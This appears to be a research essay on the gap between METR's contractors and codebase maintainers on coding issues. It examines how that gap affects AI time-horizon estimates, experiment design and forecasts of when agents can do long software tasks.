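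Review times matter because someone has to check the agent's work. Kwa and colleagues point out that, for an agent to be worth using, its total cost has to be lower than the cost of a maintainer doing the job. If a maintainer reviews one attempt by an agent and does the work herself when the attempt is no good, she spends r + (1 − p)m minutes on average, where r is the minutes she takes to review, m is the minutes she takes to do the work and p is the probability that the agent succeeds. The agent saves her time only if p is greater than r/m. With r = 3.5, it has to succeed more than 70% of the time on a five-minute issue, but only 18% of the time on a 20-minute one. The 70% is somewhat too high because easy issues were generally quicker to grade than the average. Even so, an agent can save a maintainer little time on jobs she can finish in five minutes, although the same jobs take an outsider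 more than an hour.

### What else could have produced the gap

The maintainers and baseliners differed in more than their knowledge of the code, and the measurements also have problems. Some of these differences and problems make familiarity look more valuable than it is, and others make it look less valuable.

METR picked its staff for this kind of work, and they do it all the time. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) says that people typically do tasks they specialise in, and so need less time than an average experienced engineer would. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) says that top engineers, such as employees of AI laboratories, would be faster than METR's baseliners. The staff's skill and practice therefore inflate the apparent effect of familiarity. If they would be twice as fast as the contractors on code that was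 new to both, then familiarity accounts for a factor of six, and skill and practice account for the other factor of two.

The people who wrote the issues may also have known the solution already. Maintainers often file an issue after looking into the problem, and the time they record for fixing it may not include that investigation. The one sentence in issue 8, for example, is already a diagnosis. If the maintainer who resolved issue 1 had spent ten unrecorded minutes tracing the error, the true maintainer time would be 15 minutes and the ratio about five instead of 16. Leaving out this time would also inflate the gap, possibly by a lot on short issues.

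Every maintainer time in the table is a multiple of five minutes, while the baseliner times are not, so the maintainers probably rounded their times or estimated them afterwards. If a recorded time of five minutes could mean 2.5 to 7.5 minutes, and 20 minutes could mean 17.5 to 22.5, the geometric mean of the ratios could be anywhere from 9 to 22. For issue 11, where the maintainer took less than five minutes, the true ratio is higher than the one in the table. Rounding hardly changes the differences in minutes.

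Baseliners may have lost time getting the code to run. In 19 attempts at METR's qualification tasks, people using its system for the first time spent an average of nine of about 72 minutes on setup problems. Subtracting nine minutes from each baseliner time would lower the average ratio only from 12 to 11. A real pipeline may be harder to set up than a prepared task, but even if setup had taken half an hour of each attempt, the ratio would still be about eight. Whether to count setup time depends on whether the aim is to measure the effect of knowing the code or the total time an outsider needs.

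Differences in pay, by contrast, probably make the gap between contractors and maintainers look smaller than it would be if both had the same incentives. If METR's usual bonuses applied to these issues, the contractors were hurrying, while a salaried maintainer had no particular reason to. But a contractor who had given up on the speed bonus might have worked slowly, since METR pays by the hour.

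The solutions also differed in quality. The maintainers' solutions to issues 1 and 8 both got full marks, while the baseliners' four got 1, 0.25, 1 and 0.75. The baseliners would have taken longer if they had kept working until every solution was as good as a maintainer's, so this difference also makes the gap in times look smaller than it is.

Finally, all the data come from one repository, and it is hard to say whether the gap between maintainers and contractors would be larger or smaller in others. The large open-source projects in METR's later trial of AI tools averaged 1.1 million lines of code. An outsider has far more to learn there than in a collection of analysis scripts, which suggests a larger gap. But a famous project has public documentation and years of public discussion, while METR had no reason to write its internal issues for outsiders, which suggests a smaller one.

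Together, these effects could explain much of the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each maintainer had spent five minutes on the problem before the recorded time began, that each baseliner lost nine minutes to setup, and that METR's staff would be twice as fast as the contractors on unfamiliar code. Familiarity would then account for a factor of about three, and none of these assumptions is extreme. A factor of 12 is therefore a reasonable summary of how much longer METR's contractors took than its staff, but a poor estimate of the effect of familiarity alone.

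### A crossover experiment

A better experiment would have each developer work on both familiar and unfamiliar code. Researchers can't randomly assign someone five years' experience with a codebase. METR's trial of AI tools, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), could randomise AI use because a developer can use AI on one issue and not on the next. All the developers in that trial were experienced contributors working on their own repositories, so it has no outsiders to compare them with.

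The way around this is to recruit the maintainers of two similar codebases, A and B, and give everyone issues from both. Team A are the experts on A and the outsiders on B, and team B the reverse. Suppose that the logarithm of the time someone takes is the sum of a term for her team's skill, a term for the difficulty of the issues, and an extra term f if the code is unfamiliar. The average log times are then:

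- team A on codebase A: skill of A + difficulty of A
- team B on codebase B: skill of B + difficulty of B
- team A on codebase B: skill of A + difficulty of B + f
- team B on codebase A: skill of B + difficulty of A + f

Adding the two unfamiliar averages and subtracting the two familiar ones leaves 2f, because each team's skill and each codebase's difficulty are added once and subtracted once. For example, suppose team A takes 10 minutes on its own issues and 120 on B's, while team B takes 15 minutes on its own issues and 60 on A's. The outsiders take six times as long on A's issues and eight times as long on B's. The effect of familiarity is the geometric mean of these two ratios, about 6.9. The ratios differ because team A is about 15% slower than team B in general.

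The cancellation fails if people are better suited to their own kind of project. Specialists in statistics would struggle with a web interface even if they had studied it for years. So the two codebases should use the same language and tools and deal with similar subjects. Kuang and colleagues had this problem in their experiment, in which 40 novices worked on two codebases in turn. 45% of the novices found the second codebase harder and 30% found the first harder, most commonly because they were unfamiliar with the programming language, the web technology or programming in general. Several who had seen experts' gaze traces in the first half also said the second half was harder partly because they no longer had them. The order of the codebases and the order of the issues should therefore vary between participants.

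Other precautions would address the remaining rival explanations. Everyone should get a machine on which both codebases already run. Someone who won't take part in the timing should write the issues before any participant has investigated them. Participants should all have the same pay terms and keep working until a reviewer who doesn't know who they are would merge the result. *Investigating the Impact of Forgetting in Software Development* (2022) offers a simple timing procedure, which runs from a participant's first commit (a saved change to the code), marking the issue as in progress, to her last. This avoids rounded figures but would count a lunch break as work, so screen recordings would also be useful.

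If single attempts are as noisy as METR estimates, such an experiment would need about 100 attempts, 25 for each combination of team and codebase, to estimate the effect of familiarity to within a factor of 1.25 with 80% confidence. That is less than a fifth of the number of human attempts behind METR's 2025 paper. Recruiting developers would be the harder part, especially now that many are reluctant to work without AI.

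### Timings published since

No larger study timing maintainers and outsiders on the same issues seems to have appeared since 2025. METR's *Notes* page, which lists its smaller research updates, shows no such study among its titles up to mid-November 2026. Most of the related data covers only maintainers or only outsiders. For *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025), METR ran an agent on 18 issues from the trial of AI tools. Maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on these issues, with an average of 1.3 hours, but no outsiders attempted them.

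*Who Introduces and Who Fixes?* (2025) comes closer to a comparison. It examined how students corrected code-quality problems in collaborative projects. When the student who had introduced a problem also fixed it, the problem lasted 4.6 days on average and took 3.8 commits, against 8.5 days and 6.1 commits when another student fixed it. This is weak evidence about working time, because these are calendar days, during which nobody may have worked on the problem. The two groups of problems were also different, and students may have left the hardest ones for somebody else. The other student had also been working on the same project, so they already had some familiarity with it.

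The 18 issues from METR's trial would be a good starting point for a larger comparison. The maintainers' times already exist, so only the contractors would still have to attempt the issues. The maintainers' times also cover most of the range between 20 minutes and four hours, where METR's original experiment has no baseliner times.

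## Whether the gap shrinks as tasks get longer

METR's contractors took about 12 times as long as its maintainers, but no maintainer needed more than 20 minutes for any of the issues that both groups attempted. Much of the software work that people want AI to do takes days or weeks. If the same ratio held for a job that takes a maintainer a month, an outsider would need a year. If the outsider only needed an extra hour or so to learn the codebase, the difference would be too small to notice.

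### Two models of the gap

Let m be the maintainer time for a job and b the baseliner time. In the proportional model, unfamiliarity slows down every part of the job by the same factor k:

b = k · m

The ratio b/m is then k for every job, long or short. In the fixed-cost model, the outsider spends c minutes learning what she needs to know and otherwise works as fast as a maintainer:

b = m + c

The ratio is now 1 + c/m, which falls towards 1 as the job gets longer. For the four issues with both times, the ratios have a geometric mean of about 12 and the differences average 80 minutes, which suggests values for the two constants.

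| Maintainer time | Baseliner time if k = 12 | Baseliner time if c = 80 min | Ratio if c = 80 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 1 h | 1 h 25 min | 17 |
| 20 min | 4 h | 1 h 40 min | 5 |
| 2 h | 24 h | 3 h 20 min | 1.7 |
| 8 h | 96 h | 9 h 20 min | 1.2 |

For a five-minute job the models give similar answers, but for an eight-hour job they differ by a factor of ten.

The fixed-cost and proportional models differ because they make opposite assumptions about whether what an outsider learns on one part of a job helps her with the rest. Suppose she gets 12 issues from the same codebase, each of which would take a maintainer five minutes, or an hour in total. Under the fixed-cost model, she learns everything she needs on the first issue and finishes all 12 in two hours and 20 minutes. Under the proportional model, the last issue is as unfamiliar to her as the first, and she needs 12 hours. Neither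 model is very believable, because she only has to learn what DVC is once, but the seventh issue may well be in a part of the code she has never opened.

With c = 80, the fixed-cost model predicts all four baseliner times to within 16 minutes. The proportional model does worse, mainly because it predicts four hours for issue 8, which took a maintainer 20 minutes and on which the baseliner spent 113 minutes. But the other three issues each took a maintainer five minutes, so issue 8 is the only evidence here about longer tasks. The baseliner's solution to that issue also wasn't good enough to merge. If a mergeable one would have taken her four hours, the proportional model's prediction for issue 8 would have been right.

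A mixture of the two models, b = 2m + 70, fits slightly better than either alone. The outsider spends 70 minutes learning and then works at half the maintainer's speed. This gives 80 minutes for the five-minute issues and 110 for issue 8, and is never wrong by more than 13 minutes. The contractors might work at half speed because METR's staff are more skilled or more practised, which has nothing to do with knowing the code. On an eight-hour job, the ratio would then be 2.1, and it would never fall below two however long the job was. We can't tell from the data whether the ratio levels off at one or at two.

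A baseliner time for issue 9-1, which took a maintainer 235 minutes, would have helped a great deal, but METR has none. The fixed-cost model predicts that a baseliner would take 5.25 hours, the mixture model nine hours, and the proportional model 47 hours. Single attempts are noisy, but usually by less than a factor of three, so one baseliner's attempt could probably have distinguished five hours from 47, though it could not have distinguished five from nine.

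### Contractors on SWE-bench Verified

METR has a few timings of contractors on somewhat longer jobs in other people's code. Kwa and colleagues had contractors attempt six tasks from SWE-bench Verified to check METR's results against another benchmark. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 with the announcement *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. Each task is an issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and a solution succeeds if the changed code passes a set of tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that 93 software developers reviewed the candidate tasks, three per task.

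The reviewers' main job was to find tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests, but they also estimated how long each fix would take. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked them to imagine an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. They had to say how long this engineer would need to understand the problem, arrive at a solution and write the code. There were four possible answers, and each came with an example:

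- under 15 minutes, such as adding some assertions (checks that stop the program if something is wrong) to a function
- 15 minutes to an hour, such as a small change that needs a bit of thought
- one to four hours, such as rewriting much of a function or editing several files
- over four hours, such as an obscure problem that needs a lot of research and more than 100 lines of changes

Epoch AI reports that 39% of the tasks got the first label and 52% got the second. Only three tasks got the last label, so nearly all of the remaining 9% or so got the one-to-four-hour label.

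Kwa and colleagues converted each label into a single nominal time, the geometric mean of its two limits. For the second label, this is the square root of 15 × 60, or 30 minutes. They capped the longest tasks at 16 hours. They compared the nominal times with their contractors' times.

| Label | Nominal time | Tasks timed | Average baseliner time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 min | 3.9 min | 4 | 32.9 min | 8.4 |
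| 15 min to 1 h | 30 min | 0 | – | – |
| 1 to 4 h | 120 min | 2 | 131.6 min | 1.1 |
| Over 4 h | 480 min | 0 | – | – |

The four short tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes. The two longer tasks each took between two and three hours. Kwa and colleagues count seven baselines but list only these six times, so presumably two people attempted the same task.

If the nominal times were maintainer times, this would be strong evidence against the proportional model. A factor of 8.4 on a two-hour task gives about 17 hours, and neither contractor needed more than three. The fixed-cost model with c = 80 predicts three hours and 20 minutes, which is much closer but still too high. It fails on the easiest of the short tasks, which a contractor finished in eight minutes altogether. An outsider evidently needs very little learning for some fixes, perhaps because the issue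 identifies exactly which function is wrong. If there is a fixed learning time, it is fixed only on average and varies a lot between tasks of the same length.

The ratio of 8.4 is also much less exact than it looks, because the first label, "under 15 minutes", has no lower limit. A nominal time of 3.9 minutes corresponds to a lower limit of one minute, since the square root of 1 × 15 is about 3.9. With a lower limit of five minutes, the nominal time would be 8.7 minutes and the ratio 3.8. If all four tasks deserved the full 15 minutes, the ratio would be 2.2. So the contractors took longer than the label on average, but how much longer depends mostly on how one reads "under 15 minutes".

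More importantly, nobody timed a maintainer on any of these tasks. The labels are guesses at how long a task would take an engineer who has spent a few hours with the codebase, while a maintainer may have known it for years. By comparing the labels with the contractors' times, we can learn something about how much those first few hours help, but not how much further familiarity helps.

The way the annotators estimated times could also have produced much of the apparent shrinkage. OpenAI told them to open the accepted solution before reading the issue, and showed it to them again before asking about time. Once you have seen that a fix is one line in one file, it's hard to imagine spending an hour looking for that line. The examples attached to the labels encourage the same mistake, because most of them describe the size of the change. But programmers spend far more time understanding code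 than editing it, and an outsider looking for a fault doesn't know in advance that the fix will be small. Annotators would therefore tend to underestimate the time needed for small fixes that are hard to find. They would be less likely to underestimate a large change, since its size alone would suggest a long label.

Random errors push the ratio in the same direction, through regression to the mean. Suppose the annotators had no bias but guessed too low on some tasks and too high on others. The tasks with the shortest label would then include many they had underestimated, and the tasks with a long label would include many they had overestimated. Contractors would overrun the shortest label and do comparatively well against the long ones, even if knowing the codebase made no difference.

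Kwa and colleagues conclude that the annotators' estimates are probably less accurate for the easiest tasks. That is consistent with a shrinking familiarity gap, but could be true without one. These timings show that skilled outsiders can finish some substantial jobs in large, unfamiliar projects in two or three hours, but not whether the maintainers of those projects would have needed two hours or 20 minutes.

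OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. That exposure makes the benchmark unreliable for testing new models, but it doesn't affect how long METR's contractors took.

### A calculation that adds 40 months

The choice between the two models matters most to people who extrapolate from METR's chart. In 2025 one critic of the chart used METR's range of 5 to 18 to correct the forecast of when AI agents could do a month of software work. The critic pointed out that the forecast measures the month by a newcomer's working time, so an agent would need a horizon longer than a month to replace a month of an experienced employee's work.

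The critic took a factor of ten as the middle of METR's range. The critic also thought a 50% success rate was too low for an agent that is supposed to replace people, and raised it to 80%, which requires a horizon about five times longer. Together, the two corrections multiply the required horizon by 50. That is log₂ 50, or about 5.6, extra doublings, which at seven months each makes the forecast about 40 months later.

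About 23 of those months come from the tenfold correction and 16 from the higher success rate. The total also depends on the doubling time. With the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in late 2026, the same 50-fold correction would amount to about 20 months.

Another commentator objected to the tenfold correction. The maintainers in METR's experiment had spent months building up their knowledge and then used it on jobs of a few minutes, which makes the ratio of outsider to insider time enormous. The commentator argued that if a job takes an insider one month, an outsider will typically need two, including the time to learn the context, and perhaps six in an especially tricky field. For a job like adding a new optimisation to LLVM, a large set of tools for building compilers, the ratio would probably be only two to four, or close to one for some jobs. The commentator would add "a doubling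 or so" to the forecast for missing context.

The same arithmetic shows how much depends on this one number.

| Ratio on a month-long job | Months added for context | Months added in total, with the 80% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 40 |
| 4 | 14 | 30 |
| 2 | 7 | 23 |
| 1 | 0 | 16 |

The critic agreed that the ratio should shrink as tasks get longer, and that a smaller correction might be right for projections. But the critic still wanted a large downward correction to the horizons of that time, which ranged from 50 to 90 minutes for the best models. Those horizons are about as long as the baseliners' times on METR's own issues, where the ratio was large.

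The critic also noted that a shrinking ratio would make progress look faster when measured in maintainer time. If outsiders spend a fixed 80 minutes learning the codebase, jobs that take them 100 and 200 minutes take a maintainer 20 and 120 minutes. The second job is twice as long as the first for the outsider but six times as long for the maintainer. The critic wasn't sure the ratio shrinks this way, because the tasks measured so far may be too short for outsiders to benefit much from what they learn. In that case, the ratio might stay roughly level for tasks of up to an hour or so and fall only for longer ones.

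The commentator is right that a factor of ten measured on five-minute issues is a poor guide to a month's work. But the commentator's figure of two to four is an informal estimate, and neither side had timings of long jobs. The 23 to 30 months in the table only illustrate what would follow if that estimate were right.

### Why learning may grow with the job

The ratio should eventually fall, because an outsider can begin a long job by learning the codebase and then carry on as an insider. If that takes a working month (167 hours), she'll never finish more than a month behind a maintainer, however long the job is. A month-long job would therefore take her two months at most. A ratio of 12 would be impossible on any job that takes a maintainer more than about 15 hours. On a 16-hour job, that ratio would mean 192 hours, but she would need at most 183.

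How soon this limit matters depends on how long it takes to become an insider. Kwa and colleagues suggest that new hires start to finish onboarding after about a month, but it can take more than a year. If it takes a year, an outsider would need at most 13 months for a job that takes an insider one month, so a ratio of 12 is still possible. The argument also assumes that someone who has finished onboarding is as fast as a person who has maintained the code for a decade, which is doubtful, and that the two are equally skilled. It rules out a gap that stays proportional however long the task is, but not one that stays proportional for tasks of several days or even a few weeks.

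The fixed-cost model has a different problem. Outsiders don't learn a whole codebase before they start. The contractors on METR's issues learned enough to fix one thing. A month of onboarding would have prepared them for many later issues, but they weren't paid to do that. A bigger job usually requires learning more of the code. In the billing system from earlier, someone fixing the date on an invoice needs to find the scheduling module, while someone making the whole system handle several currencies also has to understand payments, refunds, tax and old records, each of which may have its own unwritten conventions.

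An outsider's ignorance can also waste more time on a longer job. If she misunderstands the company's plans on a five-minute fix, she loses a few minutes when a reviewer rejects it. If she misunderstands them at the start of a two-month project, she may spend weeks building the wrong thing. In that case, the time lost grows with the length of the job, as in the proportional model.

Other effects make long jobs easier for outsiders. Long projects often consist largely of new code, which the maintainer doesn't know in advance either. After a few weeks, the outsider knows the part she is building as well as anyone does. She can also ask a colleague, who can explain in two minutes what would take her an afternoon to work out from the code. METR (2026) notes that most months-long human tasks require collaboration. The contractors on METR's internal issues had to work much more independently than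 a new employee would, so in an ordinary job they might have needed fewer than 80 extra minutes.

So c most likely grows with the job, but more slowly than the job does. The commentator's estimate implies this. If an outsider needs two months for work that takes a maintainer one, the extra month is about 125 times as long as the extra 80 minutes on METR's issues, while the job is 2,000 times as long as a five-minute fix.

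As a rough middle case, suppose that learning time quadruples whenever the job becomes eight times as long (c is proportional to m^(2/3)). Starting from 80 minutes of learning for a five-minute issue, the ratio of 17 would fall to 11 for a 20-minute issue, 6.5 for two hours, 4.5 for eight hours and 2.3 for a month. The exponent of two thirds is arbitrary, except that it ends up within the commentator's range. Still, the ratio could fall to about two on month-long jobs and remain large for a day's work. For an eight-hour job, the ratio is 4.5 on this curve, 1.2 in the fixed-cost model and 12 in the proportional model.

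METR's own issues don't provide enough evidence to choose between these three figures. The curve predicts 222 minutes for issue 8, and the baseliner's solution after 113 minutes was inadequate. The two longer SWE-bench Verified tasks support the fixed-cost model, but only if the annotators' guesses are close to the time maintainers would have needed.

### Measuring the gap on long jobs

Collecting more timings by METR's usual method wouldn't show whether the gap shrinks, because the method limits attempts to eight hours and excludes failed ones. An outsider can take up to 24 times as long as a maintainer on a 20-minute job and still be counted, but only twice as long on a four-hour job. More of the slowest outsiders would be excluded as the jobs got longer, so the measured ratio would shrink even if the proportional model were exactly right.

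METR mentions a partial remedy called survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a study ends before every patient has recovered or died. It would treat a failed eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours, rather than discarding it. METR says this would increase its measured task lengths. But when someone gives up out of boredom after three hours, their attempt is little evidence of how long the task takes.

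METR's existing task suite can't provide the missing evidence either. Most of its longer tasks have no human timings, as METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out, so their lengths are researchers' estimates. Those tasks are also self-contained, so even good timings would be weak evidence about jobs where familiarity matters.

A cheaper approach would be to give an outsider a series of short issues from one codebase and see how quickly she speeds up. Each issue would fit easily within a paid day, and maintainers could do a similar set for comparison. If she is slow on the first two issues and nearly as fast as a maintainer by the fifth, most of what she learned was useful throughout the codebase, and the fixed-cost model is a good approximation for larger jobs too. If she is still several times slower after 30 issues, she either has to learn something new each time or is a slower programmer.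 Giving her and the maintainers a few issues from a codebase that is new to all of them would help distinguish these explanations.

A series of small fixes isn't quite the same as one large project, because nobody has to make an early design decision and work with the consequences for weeks. Measuring how much a wrong decision slows people down would require paying outsiders to work on a real project for a month or more and comparing them with maintainers doing the same work.

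## Whether the gap inflates AI time horizons

Critics who say that unfamiliar baseliners inflate AI time horizons may mean any of three things. They may mean that the horizons are too high even for METR's own tasks, because better-prepared people would do those tasks faster. They may mean that a horizon is misleading when applied to insiders' work. Or they may mean that the gap distorts the trend, so that AI ability is growing faster or slower than METR's chart shows. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and the evidence for each is different.

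### Horizons on METR's own tasks

The horizons are too high on METR's own tasks only if the recorded human times are longer than a suitable expert would need and nothing else shortens those times by as much. METR concedes the first condition on its measurements page, where it says its times "likely overestimate how long a human expert takes" because baseliners have much less context than professionals who do equivalent work every day. It adds that the agents lack this context too.

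The 50 recordings that METR reviewed give some idea of the size of the effect. If baseliners took a third longer on long tasks because they had to remind themselves of things, a horizon of 320 minutes should be 240. The error could be larger on tasks of five to 15 minutes because of the time spent on instructions. Someone who already knew the routine might finish a ten-minute task in five.

Witkin thinks the inflation may be larger still, and he cites the 5-to-18-fold gap on METR's internal issues as near-certain evidence of it. But that gap comes from a working repository with a history, which most of METR's benchmark tasks lack. In one eight-hour task, for example, a programmer has to make a trading simulation much faster by writing code for graphics processors. The program comes with the task, so nobody has spent years maintaining it. The nearest thing to an insider is a programmer who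 writes such code every week. She would be faster than someone who writes it occasionally, but there is no reason to think she would be 12 times faster. Witkin's argument fits some tasks better. Kwa and colleagues mention one that involves fixing a subtle bug in PyTorch, a large machine-learning library that has its own maintainers.

Witkin also objects to how METR paid its baseliners. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus one bonus for succeeding and another for being the fastest, and he argues that most of them earned more by working slowly. Under the scheme as Witkin describes it, a contractor on $80 an hour whose task takes people two hours on average gets $80 more if she succeeds and a further $160 if she is the fastest. If four people attempt the task, her chance of being fastest is worth about $40, less than the $80 she earns by taking an extra hour. But she could instead spend that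 hour on a new task, at the same hourly rate and with a new chance of bonuses. Kwa and colleagues think contractors did respond this way, by guessing quickly or giving up early. METR would have to vary the pay to find out which tendency was stronger.

Other choices push the recorded times down. METR recruits unusually skilled baseliners, leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. In a January 2026 METR note on the method's limits, Kwa says the ordinary average would give times about 25% longer.

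For the newest models, the contractors' unfamiliarity may not matter much, because most of the tasks that determine those models' horizons have estimated lengths rather than contractors' times. The suite described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 31 tasks with a stated length of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the other 26. In the 2025 paper, METR based such estimates on evidence like informal test runs and the times of similar tasks, so the contractors' slowness may still have inflated them somewhat. The estimates are also less accurate than timed attempts. In its March 2026 analysis, METR found that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for single timed attempts. When it capped all task lengths at eight hours to guard against overestimates, the horizons of recent models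 fell by 10–15%.

Unfamiliarity therefore probably inflates METR's horizons for its own tasks, perhaps by a third. The baseliners' skill and the missing failures could easily cancel that out. All of these effects are far smaller than the tenfold error that the internal issues might seem to imply.

### Horizons applied to insiders' work

The criticism is much stronger when someone takes a horizon to describe what employees do, and METR agrees with it in that case. METR tells readers to picture a new hire or a freelancer, and it says on the same page that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of a high-context professional's day-to-day work. Kwa's January note also lists low context among the ways METR's benchmarks differ from real work.

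The same note describes a horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that AI can replace with a 50% success rate, but doesn't specify whose labour. If a maintainer would have fixed a bug in 20 minutes, an agent that fixes it saves her at most 20 minutes, even if a contractor would have needed two hours. Witkin makes the same point with a hypothetical in which Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes completes a task that takes a typical baseliner five hours. If an engineer with more relevant expertise needs only one hour, the five-hour figure exaggerates how much engineering work the model can replace.

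The argument holds only if an insider would otherwise have done the work in question, that insider would have been much faster than an outsider on a job of that length, and agents do about as well on the work as on METR's tasks when the comparison uses outsiders' times for both.

Insiders do most maintenance work, but companies also hire freelancers for one-off scripts, and new projects have no maintainer yet. METR's new-hire reading is right for those scripts and new projects. Insiders are clearly much faster on very short jobs, but nobody has measured their advantage on long ones. The assumption about agents rests mainly on METR's handful of internal issues, where baseliner times predicted the agents' results fairly well. That is weak evidence, and there is a good reason to doubt that the assumption holds for all office work.

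In 2025, when the best models had time horizons of about an hour, Epoch AI asked why people still write their own emails, since most emails take much less than an hour. Part of its answer was that real tasks depend on context. The author went through emails he had received and listed what an AI system would need to know to answer each one. For an email about a possible job, it would need to know whether he was interested and when he was free. For a follow-up on a project, it would need to know what he and the sender had said in an earlier conversation.

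A skilled outsider couldn't answer these emails correctly without asking the recipient, however much time she had. So there is no outsider time to put on METR's scale, and no factor for converting a time horizon into the time the recipient would need. With code, a patient outsider can usually find most of what she needs in the repository. But some software work is more like the emails, such as deciding whether to patch or rewrite a module when the choice depends on the company's plans.

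Epoch AI calls it absurd to conclude that an AI system could do every job if it could do every one-second task, a conclusion that would make all this irrelevant. Any job can be split into one-second steps, but Epoch AI argues that splitting it makes each step depend on the others. The same is true of a maintainer's work on a larger scale, since many of her jobs take five minutes only because of what she learned from earlier ones.

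*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* proposes replacing METR's self-contained tasks with ones that need as much context as an average software job, and timing people who already have that context.

Timing people who already know the codebase would give employers a more useful number, but it would be much harder. METR would have to recruit maintainers from many projects, or pay baseliners to spend weeks learning a codebase before their timed attempts. It would also have to decide how much of these people's knowledge to give the agents. Self-contained tasks avoid that decision, but readers who want to compare agents with insiders have to convert the result themselves.

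### A rough conversion to maintainer time

METR's January 2026 table gives time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. These horizons convert to very different maintainer times under the proportional and fixed-cost models of the familiarity gap.

| AI model | METR's horizon | 95% interval | Divided by 12 | Minus 80 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 32–106 min | 5 min | none |
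| GPT-5 | 214 min | 117–480 min | 18 min | 134 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 min | 170–729 min | 27 min | 240 min |

The last two columns are hypothetical figures for work in unfamiliar code. They assume, for example, that GPT-5 succeeds half the time on issues in a real codebase that take an outsider 214 minutes, as it does on METR's tasks of that length. If outsiders are 12 times slower than maintainers, a maintainer would finish such an issue in 18 minutes. If outsiders need 80 minutes to learn the code and then work as fast as maintainers, a maintainer would need 134 minutes. The columns don't apply to METR's own tasks, most of which have no codebase to learn.

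"None" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet means that every issue is longer than the model's horizon, because an outsider would still be learning the code after 60 minutes. The model could still solve some issues. One that takes a maintainer five minutes would take an outsider 85, and METR's formula, with the slope of 0.86 used earlier, gives the model a 43% chance of success at that length.

All these figures are very uncertain. From random error alone, the factor of 12 could easily be anywhere from seven to 21, which would put Claude Opus 4.5 between 15 and 46 minutes. Dividing METR's interval for that model's horizon by 12 gives a range of 14 to 61 minutes. A manager who wants to compare an agent with her own staff should count their skill and practice as well as their familiarity with the code. Someone interested only in familiarity should use a smaller factor, and a factor of three would give 107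 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

The intermediate curve from the discussion of longer tasks assumes that learning time grows with the length of the job, but more slowly. It gives horizons of 3, 19 and 34 minutes for the three models, close to the results of dividing by 12. The curve's shape is a guess, but it shows that horizons of a few hours can be far too high for maintainers' work even if the ratio shrinks as jobs get longer.

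The choice between these conversions makes a larger absolute difference at longer horizons. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish tasks of about a working week. For a 40-hour horizon in unfamiliar code, dividing by 12 gives three hours and 20 minutes of a maintainer's work, the intermediate curve gives a little over nine hours, and subtracting 80 minutes gives 38 hours and 40 minutes. Unfamiliarity therefore barely inflates the best models' horizons if it adds a fixed amount of time to each task, but inflates them 12-fold if it adds time in proportion to the task's length.

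Misreading the horizon also makes agents look more reliable than they are. A maintainer who took Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon as her own working time would expect the agent to succeed on 92% of issues that take her 20 minutes, again with a slope of 0.86. The expected success rate is 73% if those issues take an outsider 100 minutes, as the fixed-cost model predicts, or 56% if they take four hours, as the proportional model predicts.

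### Doubling times and forecast dates

Many people who accept that the horizons are wrong for insiders reply that the trend is what matters. Kwa's note says that the slope of the long-run trend was one of the most important numbers to estimate, more so than the horizon of any particular model. Epoch AI also puts more weight on the doubling time than on the current horizon. If unfamiliarity multiplies every human time by the same factor, this reply is correct. Write the horizon in baseliner time after x months as

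H(x) = H₀ · 2^(x/D)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start and D is the doubling time in months. If maintainers are ten times faster on every task, the horizon in maintainer time is H(x)/10, or (H₀/10) · 2^(x/D). The starting point is ten times lower, but D is the same.

A constant error in the human times does delay forecast dates, but by less when AI improves faster. Making up for a factor of ten takes about 3.3 doublings, which is 23 months if time horizons double every seven months and 13 months if they double every four. At the 89-day doubling time that METR calculated for the period since 2024, it takes a little under ten months.

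Kwa and colleagues worry more about errors in the slope of the trend than in the level of the horizons, and they use o1 to show why. With a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, a simple extrapolation reaches a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon delays that date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years. Because errors in the horizon move the date so little, they can say that, if the trend continues, in under a decade AI agents will do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks, even if their measurements are off by a factor of ten.

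A different kind of horizon gives a similar result. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, bases a model's horizon on where its results and people's results intersect. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by this measure would be 35.9 minutes, far from human level. But the estimated date for AI to reach human level would move only from early to late 2026.

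Witkin rejects this defence of the trend because he doubts that the errors are uniform. He argues that very short tasks presumably take everyone about the same time, while engineers with the right specialty might finish the long ones much faster than METR's baseliners did. In that case, the long tasks are shorter than METR thinks, the range of task lengths is narrower, and AI has improved more slowly than the trend suggests. His logic is sound, since only a constant factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. But the fixed-cost model implies the opposite pattern, and correcting for it would make progress look faster.

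The table below extends the earlier example, which assumed a fixed 80 minutes of learning, to longer horizons. The baseliner-time horizon doubles with each row.

| Horizon in baseliner time | Horizon in maintainer time | Growth from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 min | 20 min | – |
| 200 min | 120 min | 6× |
| 400 min | 320 min | 2.7× |
| 800 min | 720 min | 2.3× |
| 1,600 min | 1,520 min | 2.1× |

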